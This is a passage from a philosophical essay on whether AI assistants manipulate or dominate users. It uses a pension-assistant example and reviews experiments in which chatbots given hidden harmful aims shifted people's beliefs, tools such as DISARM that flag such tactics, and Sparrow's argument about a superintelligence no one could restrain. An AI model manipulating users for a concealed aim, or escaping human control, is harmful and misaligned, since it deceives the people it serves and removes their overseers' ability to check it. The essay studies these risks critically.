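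Someone who disagrees about the hypnotist will not accept the plates as a case of manipulation without domination. The case is more convincing if, one evening, the woman asks for a second helping and her partner tells her that the pasta is finished, although half a pan is left. Her partner has now manipulated her on any plausible account, and her consent to smaller plates doesn't excuse the lie. But her partner has gained no new power over her, because she can look in the pan or end the arrangement tomorrow.

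A republican might object that the lie, at least, was uncontrolled, because her partner has stopped acting on her terms. That is true, but anyone who acts for someone else can break the terms. A clerk who embezzles from his employer wrongs her without becoming her master, as long as she can inspect the accounts and sack him. If the possibility of a breach were enough for domination, nobody could control an agent capable of misbehaving, and republicans could not recommend control as a remedy for domination.

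### When the user can overrule the assistant

Suppose the woman with the pension assistant can now inspect a record of every message and the reason for its wording. She can also easily reset the assistant to neutral wording or move to a rival, and the maker cannot withdraw these options without her agreement. The assistant uses the version of its advice that warns of a £90 shortfall, because more customers in trials chose the higher contribution rate after reading it. She reads the message, feels alarmed and chooses the higher rate.

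If the wording was chosen only because it works, Klenk would call this manipulation, even though the figure is correct. Yet the person being nudged controls the power behind it in much the same way as Helen controls Daniel's. Capasso could also accept this description, since she holds that only uncontrolled manipulation makes people unfree.

But the pension customer may never use her controls. If she doesn't notice that the wording has influenced her, she has no reason to inspect the record or reset anything. The owner of the candy cabinet, by contrast, knows that it is locked, so she knows when to ask for the key. The pension customer is more like the rider who has fallen asleep, and the manipulation may help keep her from noticing its influence. She feels relieved to have raised her contributions and sees nothing to complain about. Sætra and Mills observe that people often identify with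 a will that someone else has subverted.

Schmidt's test of the watchful person is a partial answer, because a customer could, with reasonable effort, look up the message and learn the reason for its wording. The record would need to include which bias the nudge targets and who decided to use it, since Sætra and Mills point out that people can know about a nudge without knowing these things. With a good record, she has control in the sense that she can find out about the nudge and stop it. But this is little comfort to a customer who never looked and would have objected immediately if she had known.

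How much this matters depends on whether the influence also affects her willingness to check the record. A loss frame that only makes her save more leaves her as able as before to open it. If the assistant also persuades her that she needn't bother with the record, it weakens the control that was supposed to protect her. Similarly, Othello is a general and could dismiss Iago, his ensign, at any time, but this authority gives him little protection once Iago has made himself the one person Othello trusts.

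So manipulation can occur without domination, but only as long as the person it affects, or someone acting for her, can still discover it and do something about it. Daniel's flattery easily meets that condition, but a long campaign to make Helen distrust everyone else in the office might not.

### Can an assistant manipulate without intending to?

An engineer who chose the alarming wording because it sold more pension contributions would be the obvious manipulator, but perhaps nobody chose it. Klenk describes software that tests two versions of a web page on visitors and automatically adopts the more successful one. The site's owner wants sales and never asks how the winning page gets them, and that page may contain a well-known manipulative design. On the trickery account, this is not manipulation, because nobody intended to trick anyone. Klenk thinks that result is wrong, and that the problem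 gets worse if the influence comes from an AI system with no intentions.

Klenk rejects the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, although they look more promising for AI because both can be defined without mentioning intentions. To apply the hidden-influence account, we have to know what must be hidden. If it is that an AI system produced the text, every unlabelled AI answer is manipulative, however helpful. If it is the psychological process, the account counts many harmless influences as manipulation, because people are unaware of much of what goes into their decisions. The account also misses open manipulation, such as making it tiresome to cancel a subscription.

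The bypassing account has a similar problem. People who trust a source often believe what it tells them without deliberating, and Klenk doesn't consider ordinary testimony manipulative. This matters for assistants because much of what they do resembles testimony. A customer who asks for her pension balance and believes the answer without reasoning about it has not been manipulated.

Klenk instead adapts his own account, which he earlier framed as carelessness and now calls indifference. He applies it to machines by asking about the function of a means of influence rather than anyone's motive. A video site's prompt to watch another video is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to show them reasons to watch. Klenk also suggests looking for indifference by working out what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user,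 and comparing that with what it did produce.

This comparison might be fairly easy to make in the pension assistant's case. An assistant that aimed to help the customer understand her choice would probably tell her what each rate would cost her now and pay her later, and it might mention her expensive loan. If the real message mentions only the shortfall, that is some evidence of indifference. The comparison is less useful where people disagree about what would help someone see her reasons, and Klenk accepts that this part of the account needs more work. He also sees a risk that generative AI would always count as manipulative, which would make the charge useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

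Even so, the functional version is the best of these accounts for an assistant without intentions, because it explains why it matters how the wording was selected. But it changes what the charge of manipulation means. Nobody can sensibly blame the assistant, so the complaint has to be against the people who let it pursue results without regard to how it got them.

The two wrongs also differ in what can commit them. Since Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, an assistant that is not an agent cannot dominate anyone, though its maker can. If Klenk is right that a system can function manipulatively without intentions, such an assistant could still manipulate its users.

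### Experiments on manipulation by language models

Researchers have begun to test whether conversations with AI systems of this kind change people's minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the statement again.

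The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. The assistant had a harmful hidden incentive, a benevolent one or none, and in each case it either used a profile of the participant or did not. The harmful incentives included selling things, extracting personal data and making people dependent on the assistant. In the conditions with a hidden incentive, the researchers also prompted the assistant to use manipulative tactics.

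Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. A smaller study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants found almost the same figure. But the changes varied widely, with a median close to zero, and the standardized effects were small (Cohen's d was about 0.15 in one study and 0.17 in the other, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small). The 16-point average also includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure how much the manipulation added to the effect of an ordinary conversation.

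The study has other limits, most of which Shen and colleagues acknowledge. They measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. They avoided high-stakes topics for ethical reasons, which may have made the effects smaller. And someone who gives a statement about investing a higher rating won't necessarily move their savings.

An earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to real choices. As Shen and colleagues summarize it, people who talked to an AI system with a hidden manipulative objective shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. A hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies. This suggests that forbidding a list of tactics may not prevent manipulation. It also fits Klenk's view that the aim behind an influence matters more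 than whether it uses a recognizable trick.

These studies are good evidence that AI systems with concealed aims can influence people. They are less informative about whether a particular influence was manipulative, because a good argument can also change someone's mind substantially, and manipulation can fail. Shen and colleagues found that existing tools for detecting manipulative tactics barely predicted how far people's beliefs would move. Klenk gives a reason to doubt that such tools could identify manipulation from the text alone. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why someone says it.

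We can learn even less about domination from the experiments. Shen and colleagues could deceive participants only within limits that an ethics board had approved. Participants consented to the procedure without knowing about the hidden incentives, which the researchers revealed at the end. So the researchers' power was subject to an outside check even while their assistant was misleading people. A company could give the same model the same instructions with no such check, and people's ratings might change by the same amount.

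Better measurements of belief would not show whether anyone could make the company change those instructions. They could show that a company is able to influence people, which is part of what domination requires. But if its assistant had never tried to change anyone's mind, there would be no effect to measure, even though the company might still be free to have it start trying.

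## Dominating without manipulating

Suppose the maker redesigns the pension assistant so that it no longer manipulates the customer. It shows her what each contribution rate would cost her today and pay her in retirement, and it reminds her of the expensive loan she might want to pay off first. It still fills in a rate every year, but it tells her so, explains the choice and lets her change it with one tap. The maker chose this design because it helps customers understand their options. Klenk would not call this manipulation, because the maker is not indifferent to the customer's reasons, and neither would Dowding and Oprea, because nothing is hidden.

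But she has come to depend on the assistant. It holds ten years of her payslips, files her tax return and does sums she has forgotten how to do. Its maker can still change how the assistant behaves at any time, without asking her or anyone who represents her.

Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021) that a person is free only if she has an adequate degree of autonomy and agency and nobody dominates her. Algorithms can threaten her freedom by exploiting weaknesses in her agency or by helping someone dominate her. The improved assistant exploits no weakness in its user's agency, and it probably makes her a better judge of her own savings. The remaining question is whether its maker dominates her.

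### How dependence creates power

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains how depending on someone puts you in their power. She borrows the idea from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. If I can't reach my goal unless you do something for me, you have the power to let me reach it or not. Maas's example is a bank that uses software to score loan applications. An applicant can't approve her own loan, so she depends on the bank and on the people who built and run its software.

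Such a power may dominate her to a greater or lesser degree. Maas asks whether the applicant could go to another bank, whether she wants the money for a house or just as spare cash, and whether anyone at the bank has to answer for the software's decisions. In early work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the republican theorist Frank Lovett similarly asked how hard it would be for someone to leave. A worker who could easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on her employer for him to dominate her.

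The pension customer could move to a rival assistant, but she would have to transfer ten years of records and check that nothing was missing. Her retirement matters more to her than spare cash, and nobody at the maker has to answer to her for the advice. So she depends on the maker a good deal, though less than she would if it had no rivals.

### Sparrow's friendly master

A well-known argument that good treatment is not enough for freedom concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any human at almost everything. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, remarked that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would be happy with that. Many people who worry about superintelligence therefore ask how to make it friendly. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow replied that a friendly superintelligence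 would still be our master, just as a kind owner is still a pet's master.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. We should want freedom.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want there to be no friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should want there to be no friendly superintelligence.

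Few people would deny that freedom is worth wanting, and Pettit adds that justice and democracy depend on it. Step 2 relies on the republican definition of freedom. Someone who thinks that only actual interference makes people unfree could reject this step, since a friendly machine might never interfere with anyone.

Step 3 needs the most defence. Sparrow supports it by claiming that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices without our having any reliable control over it.

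Sparrow considers whether a friendly machine could avoid dominating us. Interfering only for our own good would not be enough, since a benevolent dictator might do the same. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the machine might ask us what we want and then carry out our wishes, more like a civil service than a government. But he thinks a government is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary. Nobody could overthrow a machine clever enough to defeat every attempt to restrain it. People would also have good reason to flatter it, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them, so they would fail Pettit's eyeball test.

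Perhaps engineers could build the machine so that it could never want to harm us. Sparrow doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence, or that the result would still be an agent. He also worries that a machine with fixed motives might keep acting on a mistaken idea of our interests. Luck is less troubled by the point about agency, because most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

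Pettit's theory may also be more permissive here than Sparrow allows, since a machine that really couldn't turn against us would seem to have the kind of disabling inner restraint that Pettit accepts. But this would not help the pension customer, because even if the maker has trained her assistant to be incapable of lying, the maker can retrain it.

Sparrow concludes that if research on AI might lead to superintelligence, our concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to stop it. Luck explains why this matters by comparing it to flying. People board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they wouldn't need to know the odds of a crash before deciding to stay at home.

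### Would it be so bad?

Luck tests the argument by putting God in the machine's place. He assumes only that God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence, and allows that God might never intervene in the world. All of Sparrow's reasons still apply. God's goodness would not give us control, and we could not remove God from power or look God in the eye as equals. So anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Pettit himself once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he recommends.

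Luck rejects the first premise, at least if it means that we should want as much freedom as possible. He describes a future in which new technology has made humanity decadent and fearful. To protect its life of luxury, humanity decides to attack every alien civilization that might one day rival it. In one version, a friendly superintelligence cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In another, the machine can act against them, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates us in it.

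He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while something well-meaning and wise can still step in when that would be right. He finds some support in the work of Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing this power altogether would deprive children of care and intimacy.

The story about the aliens is persuasive partly because humanity is about to do something monstrous to others. Republicans could also prefer the second future, since the machine's intervention saves countless aliens from domination or death. The story gives less support to uncontrolled power over someone like the pension customer, whose choice of a contribution rate endangers no one. She also isn't a child, and Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. He also says he is not particularly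 confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

Luck never denies that the friendly machine would dominate us. He and Sparrow disagree about how much that would matter, and neither supposes that the machine has lied to or manipulated anyone. If they are right, domination does not require manipulation.

But a superintelligence could kill us, so it could clearly interfere in our choices. The pension assistant seems able only to fill in a form and talk.

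### Can honest persuasion dominate anyone?

People influence one another honestly all the time. The philosopher Rainer Forst defines power as the ability to get someone to think or do something she otherwise would not have (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By this definition, a teacher who shows a pupil a new way to solve a maths problem has an innocent kind of power over him, as does a friend who gently persuades you to see a doctor.

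Now imagine that engineers have sealed the pension assistant. Nobody, including the maker, can ever get it to do anything except explain the options fully and fairly and fill in a default that customers can easily change. Its explanations might be so good that almost everyone takes its advice. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could use it to interfere with a customer in Pettit's sense. This suggests an argument about nudging in general:

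1. An agent dominates someone only if it has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices.
2. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it or misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do so.
3. Honest persuasion does none of these things, and neither does an openly explained default that is easy to change.
4. So an agent that can do nothing else does not dominate her.
5. So a nudger who does dominate her must also be able to misrepresent her options or to change the options themselves.

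Pettit counts deception and manipulation as misrepresentation. A nudger who controls only how options are presented can therefore dominate people only if she could deceive or manipulate them and they could not stop her.

The two wrongs are still distinct, because the nudger need never use this capacity. Suppose your neighbour has a key to your house and won't give it back. To explain why this bothers you, you would have to mention burglary or something like it. But you would have good reason to want the key back even if your neighbour had never set foot inside. Similarly, we may need the idea of manipulation to explain what the maker of the pension assistant could do to its customer, but it doesn't follow that the maker has done it or ever will.

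Unlike the imaginary maker, the real one has not sealed anything, so it could tell the assistant tomorrow to exaggerate the benefits of saving more. Shen and colleagues needed only a prompt to make GPT-4o use manipulative tactics in their experiments, so a few lines of text may be enough to make an honest assistant dishonest. The maker also has power over the options themselves, and could drop the lowest rates from the list or charge customers a fee for choosing them.

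If the maker did this openly, it would interfere with the customer without manipulating her. So a company that could never mislead its customers, and therefore could not manipulate them, might still dominate them if it could cut the list of rates whenever it liked.

Sealing an assistant would also take more than preventing it from stating falsehoods. Molly told Tom only truths about the height of Sue's former boyfriends and still misled him. A maker that could choose which truths its customers heard, and when, could mislead them the same way. To show that it can only persuade honestly, the maker would have to give up this choice too, and it is hard to think of a company that has.

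### Wider and narrower ideas of interference

The argument depends on Pettit's list of ways to interfere, and Maas uses a longer one. Hers includes manipulating someone into choosing an option, with nudging and hypnosis as examples. If every nudge is interference, even the sealed assistant interferes when it sets a default, and step 3 is false. But this objection assumes that nudges are manipulative, which their defenders dispute. Neither Noggle's account of manipulation nor Dowding and Oprea's gives a reason to count a well-explained pension default as manipulative.

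Maas's list also includes withholding the means that someone needs to reach her goal, which is a more serious challenge to the argument. Tom O'Shea makes a related point about medical care. If someone has difficulty moving around and no one will drive her to the clinic, she may never get there, even though nobody has interfered with her. O'Shea thinks that a focus on interference makes it hard to see that people who could withhold such help may have arbitrary power over her.

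The maker of the sealed assistant could also switch it off in the week when the customer has to choose her rate. She has forgotten how to do her own sums, and the assistant has her payslips, so she might be unable to make a sensible choice in time. If withholding help counts as interference, the maker may dominate her even though the assistant can only speak honestly. Her dependence then not only makes it hard to leave but also gives the maker a power over her that it would not have over someone more self-reliant.

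The maker might also not dominate her at all on narrower accounts of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Christopher McCammon, who wants to keep the idea of domination from applying too easily. He reserves it for power suited to coercion, which can stop people from pursuing their aims whatever reasons they have. A slaveholder has such power because he can make disobedience worse for a slave than almost any act of obedience.

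The ability to reword some pension advice probably doesn't meet that standard, because most nudges have modest effects, as did the manipulative chatbot that Shen and colleagues tested. The ability to close her account or block every low rate would more plausibly meet it. Critics of nudging who accept McCammon's account should therefore focus less on what the assistant could say and more on what the maker could do to the plan. They still wouldn't need to show that anyone had manipulated her.

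### Is the assistant itself the master?

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence would be an agent. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, discuss much simpler systems, such as cameras that fine drivers for running red lights and algorithms that decide on bail. These systems have no will or intentions, so on Pettit's account they cannot dominate anyone. Sparks and Jayaram also argue that governments could often reduce domination by replacing officials with such systems.

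They give the example of a law that allows police officers to search anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Citizens may have approved the law democratically, and people may be able to complain about a search afterwards. But because the standard is vague, much depends on what the individual officer decides. An automated system would apply its rule the same way every time, so people wouldn't have to worry about an officer's mood or whether they had been polite enough.

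In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote from their concerns in 2022. So they do not really disagree with Sparrow, who has that kind of AI in mind. The pension assistant may fall in between. Republicans usually say that an agent is something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires, and it is debatable whether an assistant that plans how to reach a goal has that ability.

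The customer's complaint doesn't depend on whether the assistant is an agent. The maker may dominate her through the assistant even if it isn't one. If it is, both of them may dominate her, just as a foreman and the factory owner above him can both have power over the same workers.

Sparks and Jayaram anticipate the objection that automated systems are merely tools through which some people impose their will on others. They reply that even then it is better to live under general rules laid down in advance than under officials who decide each case as they please. Lovett similarly says that when a powerful group writes laws for its own benefit, everyone else at least knows where they stand and can plan their lives without currying favour.

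Sparks and Jayaram describe the further conditions that many republicans would want met. The people's representatives would have to introduce the system, citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it would have to rely only on considerations everyone could accept. A bank that scores loan applications to suit itself meets none of these conditions, and they say its algorithm would simply transmit the will of its creators.

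The maker of the pension assistant is more like the bank than like a democratic government. It doesn't even offer the more modest benefit of fixed rules, since it can change the assistant's behaviour at any time and could have it treat two customers differently on the same afternoon. The assistant's lack of moods doesn't help the customer if the maker can update it on a whim.

Sparks and Jayaram also admit some unease about being governed by machines. If an official treats you badly, you can blame him, and he may feel it and change his mind. You can criticize an automated system, but resenting it makes little sense. You could blame its designers, but they are further from the decision and may say, sometimes truthfully, that they couldn't have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being open to one another's blame may be part of living together as free and equal citizens. If so, customers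 lose something when an assistant replaces a human adviser, even if the assistant never treats them unfairly.

### The people behind the software

Maas says that the people who develop and deploy AI systems dominate the people affected by them, and that when she writes of a technology dominating someone, this is shorthand. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*, take a similar view of taxi and food delivery apps. Algorithms help to sustain the arrangement, but the company's owners and managers are the ones who dominate the workers.

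No single programmer at the maker has much power over the pension customer, so Maas considers the combined power of everyone who shapes a system, including managers, programmers, outside experts and the organization that uses it. This makes sense when they all work for one company, which can act as a group. It works less well when the system relies on open-source code by people who have never heard of the company. These contributors have no joint plans and can't change the system's output now. On Pettit's view, the maker would dominate the customer but the contributors would not.

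Maas also emphasizes that developers often can't explain why a learning system produced a particular result, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. This is a real problem, but it may count against a charge of domination, because an agent has to control a system to impose its will through it. If the maker had no idea how an update would affect the assistant's advice, customers would have good reason to worry about mistakes but less reason to think they were subject to the maker's will. The maker can impose more on customers as it gets better at controlling the assistant.

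As Schmidt says, transparency is not enough for control. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, though nothing forces him to serve their interests. The maker of the improved assistant is in much the same position.

### Choosing a master

Some theorists would say this still misses the real source of the problem. Maas raises two awkward questions for anyone who thinks developers dominate users: who is dominated, and when does the domination start? She discusses software that the Dutch authorities used to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, which was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality. Maas is Dutch and has no children, but might have some one day. She asks whether the people behind the software already dominate her, or would only once she made a claim.

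One answer is that such systems dominate only groups that society already treats as inferior. Maas thinks this leaves out too many people, since new technology can disrupt anyone's life, including a teacher's or a scriptwriter's. She instead blames an economic order that lets companies release inventions before rules exist to govern them. On this view, innovators dominate everyone in a digital society, including people who have not yet encountered their products.

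This explains well why nobody checks the makers of AI assistants. It is less convincing as an account of who dominates whom, because companies that have not invented anything yet are like Pettit's unorganized neighbours.

An older idea identifies the structural problem better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the nineteenth-century labour republicans, who complained that workers without land or tools had to find a boss. A worker looking for a job might not have a master yet, but she could not earn a living without one. The pension customer could be in a similar position. She can leave her assistant for a rival, but if every maker can change its product at will, she only chooses which maker will have power over her. If managing a pension without an assistant became impractical, she could no longer refuse them all.

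Most republicans would still say that only the makers dominate her, and that the market helps them do so. But they can agree that she has a complaint that no single maker could resolve. A company that gave its customers full control over its assistant would free them from its own power, but not from that of its competitors.

### One customer and five million

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar make a more general distinction between interactional and structural objections. They write about using AI to analyse people's data and target them with messages meant to change their behaviour. An interactional objection is that this practice wrongs some individual, who has a claim against it whatever anyone else thinks. Structural objections concern how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, or what its small effects add up to. Nobody has an individual claim to a particular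 distribution of these things, so society has to decide collectively which one it wants.

Benn and Lazar think critics have concentrated too much on the interactional side. Most targeted advertising has little effect on any one person, and little may be at stake if it makes her switch brands. But a message with a slight chance of influencing each person can have a considerable effect on a large group, and a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They call this stochastic manipulation. It doesn't gravely wrong most of the individuals, partly because someone who tries to manipulate you with little hope of success shows you less disrespect than someone who is sure to succeed. They are more troubled that a few people can influence whole populations.

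Manipulation can be a structural wrong, and domination can be an interactional one. Stochastic manipulation is a structural problem, although it consists of many small attempts to manipulate individuals. The maker's power over one pension customer is a relation between two agents, and she would have the same complaint if she were the maker's only customer.

The distinction reveals a further worry about the honest assistant. Suppose five million people use it, and its clear explanations lead one in fifty of them to save more. None of these 100,000 people has a complaint about the advice, because it was accurate and they were free to ignore it. Yet the maker has changed how much a country saves. If the maker had instead chosen to explain the case for paying off debts first, it might have changed how much the country borrows.

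Even if the maker had permanently restricted the assistant to being honest, Benn and Lazar could still object that a private company should not have so much influence over a population that never agreed to it. This influence would not dominate any of the customers on Pettit's account, because it is not on his list of ways to interfere. Schmidt's broader idea of alien control would include it, but critics who rely on that idea must explain why a popular newspaper or a gifted teacher does not dominate people too.

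## Remedies that change the influence: disclosure, opt-outs, reasons and bans

Most proposals for making nudges acceptable leave the nudger in place but change how she influences people. They require her to disclose the nudge, make it easy to refuse, give reasons, or avoid the worst techniques. The maker of the pension assistant might put a notice beside the default rate, offer a one-tap refusal and explain each option more fully. A law might also forbid the maker from misleading customers into serious harm. These measures all partly answer the manipulation objection, because they change how the assistant influences its user. Their effect on the maker's power over the user is less clear.

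### Does disclosure spoil a nudge?

Luc Bovens, whose test of the watchful person Schmidt adopted, wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested disclosure with advance directives, which state what treatment people would want if they became too ill to say. Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical directive with the answers already ticked. They were randomly assigned default answers that favoured either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. Some learned about the defaults before starting and others only after finishing.

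On five specific treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes, the default clearly affected people who were not warned about it. On average, 46.9% of them chose comfort when comfort was the default, against 30.2% when prolonging life was the default. Among people who were warned, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, so the gap shrank from about 17 points to about 10. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can disclose defaults with little loss of effect, but this seems to understate the loss, which was about two-fifths for these treatments.

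The warning may also have made people think harder. Those who received it left about 22% of the treatment decisions to someone else, compared with 28% among those who did not. They also chose comfort more often under both defaults. More than three-quarters of participants, whichever form they had, said comfort was their overall goal. The warned group's detailed choices therefore came closer to what they said they wanted, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

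Later studies are more favourable to disclosure. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 on a standardized scale where 0.2 counts as small. But two corrections for publication bias reduced this advantage to roughly zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage disappeared in the studies that included a group with no nudge. In several studies, the message disclosing the nudge also asked participants to help the researchers.

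Defaults account for 103 of the 117 comparisons. Only two comparisons come from field studies, both about food, and they show almost no difference between open and covert nudges. In the review *Transparency and nudging* (2024), Michaelsen also finds that disclosure does not generally weaken nudges, but warns that weaknesses in the studies limit the conclusions. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that defaults need secrecy, but there is much less evidence about framing, which Schmidt considered harder to spot.

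Some people may also react badly to disclosure even when it makes no difference on average. Psychologists call the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose "reactance". Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found no overall loss of effectiveness from disclosing a default in an online experiment (with 623 participants, according to an earlier report by Schütze and colleagues). People who took longer to decide kept the default more often when they knew about it, but the more reactant people among them opted out more often. An earlier experiment on climate protection by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues had found no evidence that reactance changes the effect of disclosure. Even if it does, a critic of manipulation should be pleased when people who dislike being nudged find out and opt out.

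### Open, but still manipulative?

A default that works as well after disclosure as before is no longer hidden, so on the hidden-influence account it is no longer manipulative, at least for people who read the notice. Dowding and Oprea would agree if the nudger sincerely explains her purpose.

On the bypassing account, whether disclosure stops a default savings rate from being manipulative depends on why employees still keep the rate after being told about it. If an employee is deferring to an expert, a notice gives her a better reason to do so, since it confirms that somebody chose the rate for her benefit. If she keeps the rate through inertia, a notice doesn't turn her inertia into a judgement about saving.

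Loewenstein and colleagues ruled out deference in their experiment by telling participants that other people had received forms with the opposite answers ticked, so nobody could sensibly read the ticks as a recommendation. The default still moved people who knew about it by 10 points. Participants then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. Among those who had learned about the default only after the first form, a gap of 11 points remained. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the original default may have changed how people thought about the question, or that people wanted to be consistent or did not bother to reconsider. Only the first explanation involves thinking about the treatments, and a random tick would still have set the direction of that thinking.

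So disclosure can end trickery without ending the kind of influence that critics dislike. It also wouldn't satisfy Klenk if the maker disclosed for the wrong reason. A review of 87 tests, summarized by the University of Pennsylvania, found that explaining how a nudge works was the only form of openness that seemed to make nudges more effective. A maker that read this might add an explanation purely to raise contributions, without caring any more about the customer's reasons than before.

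The notice also does not reduce the maker's power. It may help a journalist or consumer group find out what the maker is doing, but the maker decides what information the notice includes.

### Labelling persuasive AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. Experiments suggest that such disclosure has little effect on persuasion.

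In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference to this increase, even though nearly everyone told that an AI had written the message believed it.

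Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative disclosure than an AI label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. It moved views by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

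The plain label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The pension customer also knows that her assistant is an AI, so she would learn more from a notice that the maker had chosen the assistant's warning about a £90 shortfall because more customers raised their contributions after reading it.

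These results look very different from those for defaults, where disclosure did little to weaken the effect. One likely reason is that a default chosen for your benefit may seem harmless once you know about it, whereas few people want to hear that a chatbot has been instructed to change their minds and hide the fact. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment cannot show which of these mattered most.

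Weaker persuasion also does not show that participants reasoned better. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and some participants may have dismissed good arguments because they disliked the campaign's methods. Participants who saw the instructions reported mentally arguing back more, which is a better sign, but it does not show that they argued well.

As a remedy for domination, this kind of disclosure depends on the honesty of the company that provides it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize that the company could misreport its purpose, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Unlike the notice alone, an auditor who could punish a false notice would be a real check on the company.

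### Exposing tactics as they happen

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulation during a conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, it tags each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. If the user opens a tagged reply, she sees the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it may be working on her and what hidden aim it may serve.

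Smith and colleagues tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot, adapted from Shen and colleagues' experiments, had a hidden aim that would harm them. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. DISARM's users disputed what the chatbot told them in 28% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. They offered no resistance in about 40%, and users who resisted less often tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. This does not prove that arguing back protected people, since those who were hardest to persuade may also have argued most.

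The much smaller shift in beliefs is the most encouraging result so far for people facing a manipulative assistant. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether similar warnings would also make people less willing to take honest advice. This matters for the pension assistant because its advice is usually right.

DISARM also relied on information that a customer would not have. The researchers made the chatbot plan each reply in advance, including which tactic it would use, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When they tried to have tactics identified from the text alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. This fits Klenk's point that the same sentence can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

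To protect the pension customer in the same way, someone would need access to the assistant's plans, which the maker controls. The maker could refuse to share them or later stop sharing them, so a tool that relies on them can show the customer what the assistant is doing to her only while the maker allows it.

### Who sets the cost of refusing?

Defenders of nudging have always relied on the right to opt out, and in 2013 the philosopher Yashar Saghai made this requirement stricter. In his view, a nudge must leave every option available and also be easy to resist. The person must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself acting on it, and the situation must not make either difficult. A subliminal message fails because nobody can notice it, and a display of cigarettes by the till might fail for someone trying to give up smoking.

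The political philosopher Chris Mills has argued that being easy to resist also keeps nudges from dominating people. This argument has some force, since it is hard to see how anyone can impose her will on you if you can easily resist her influence whenever you like.

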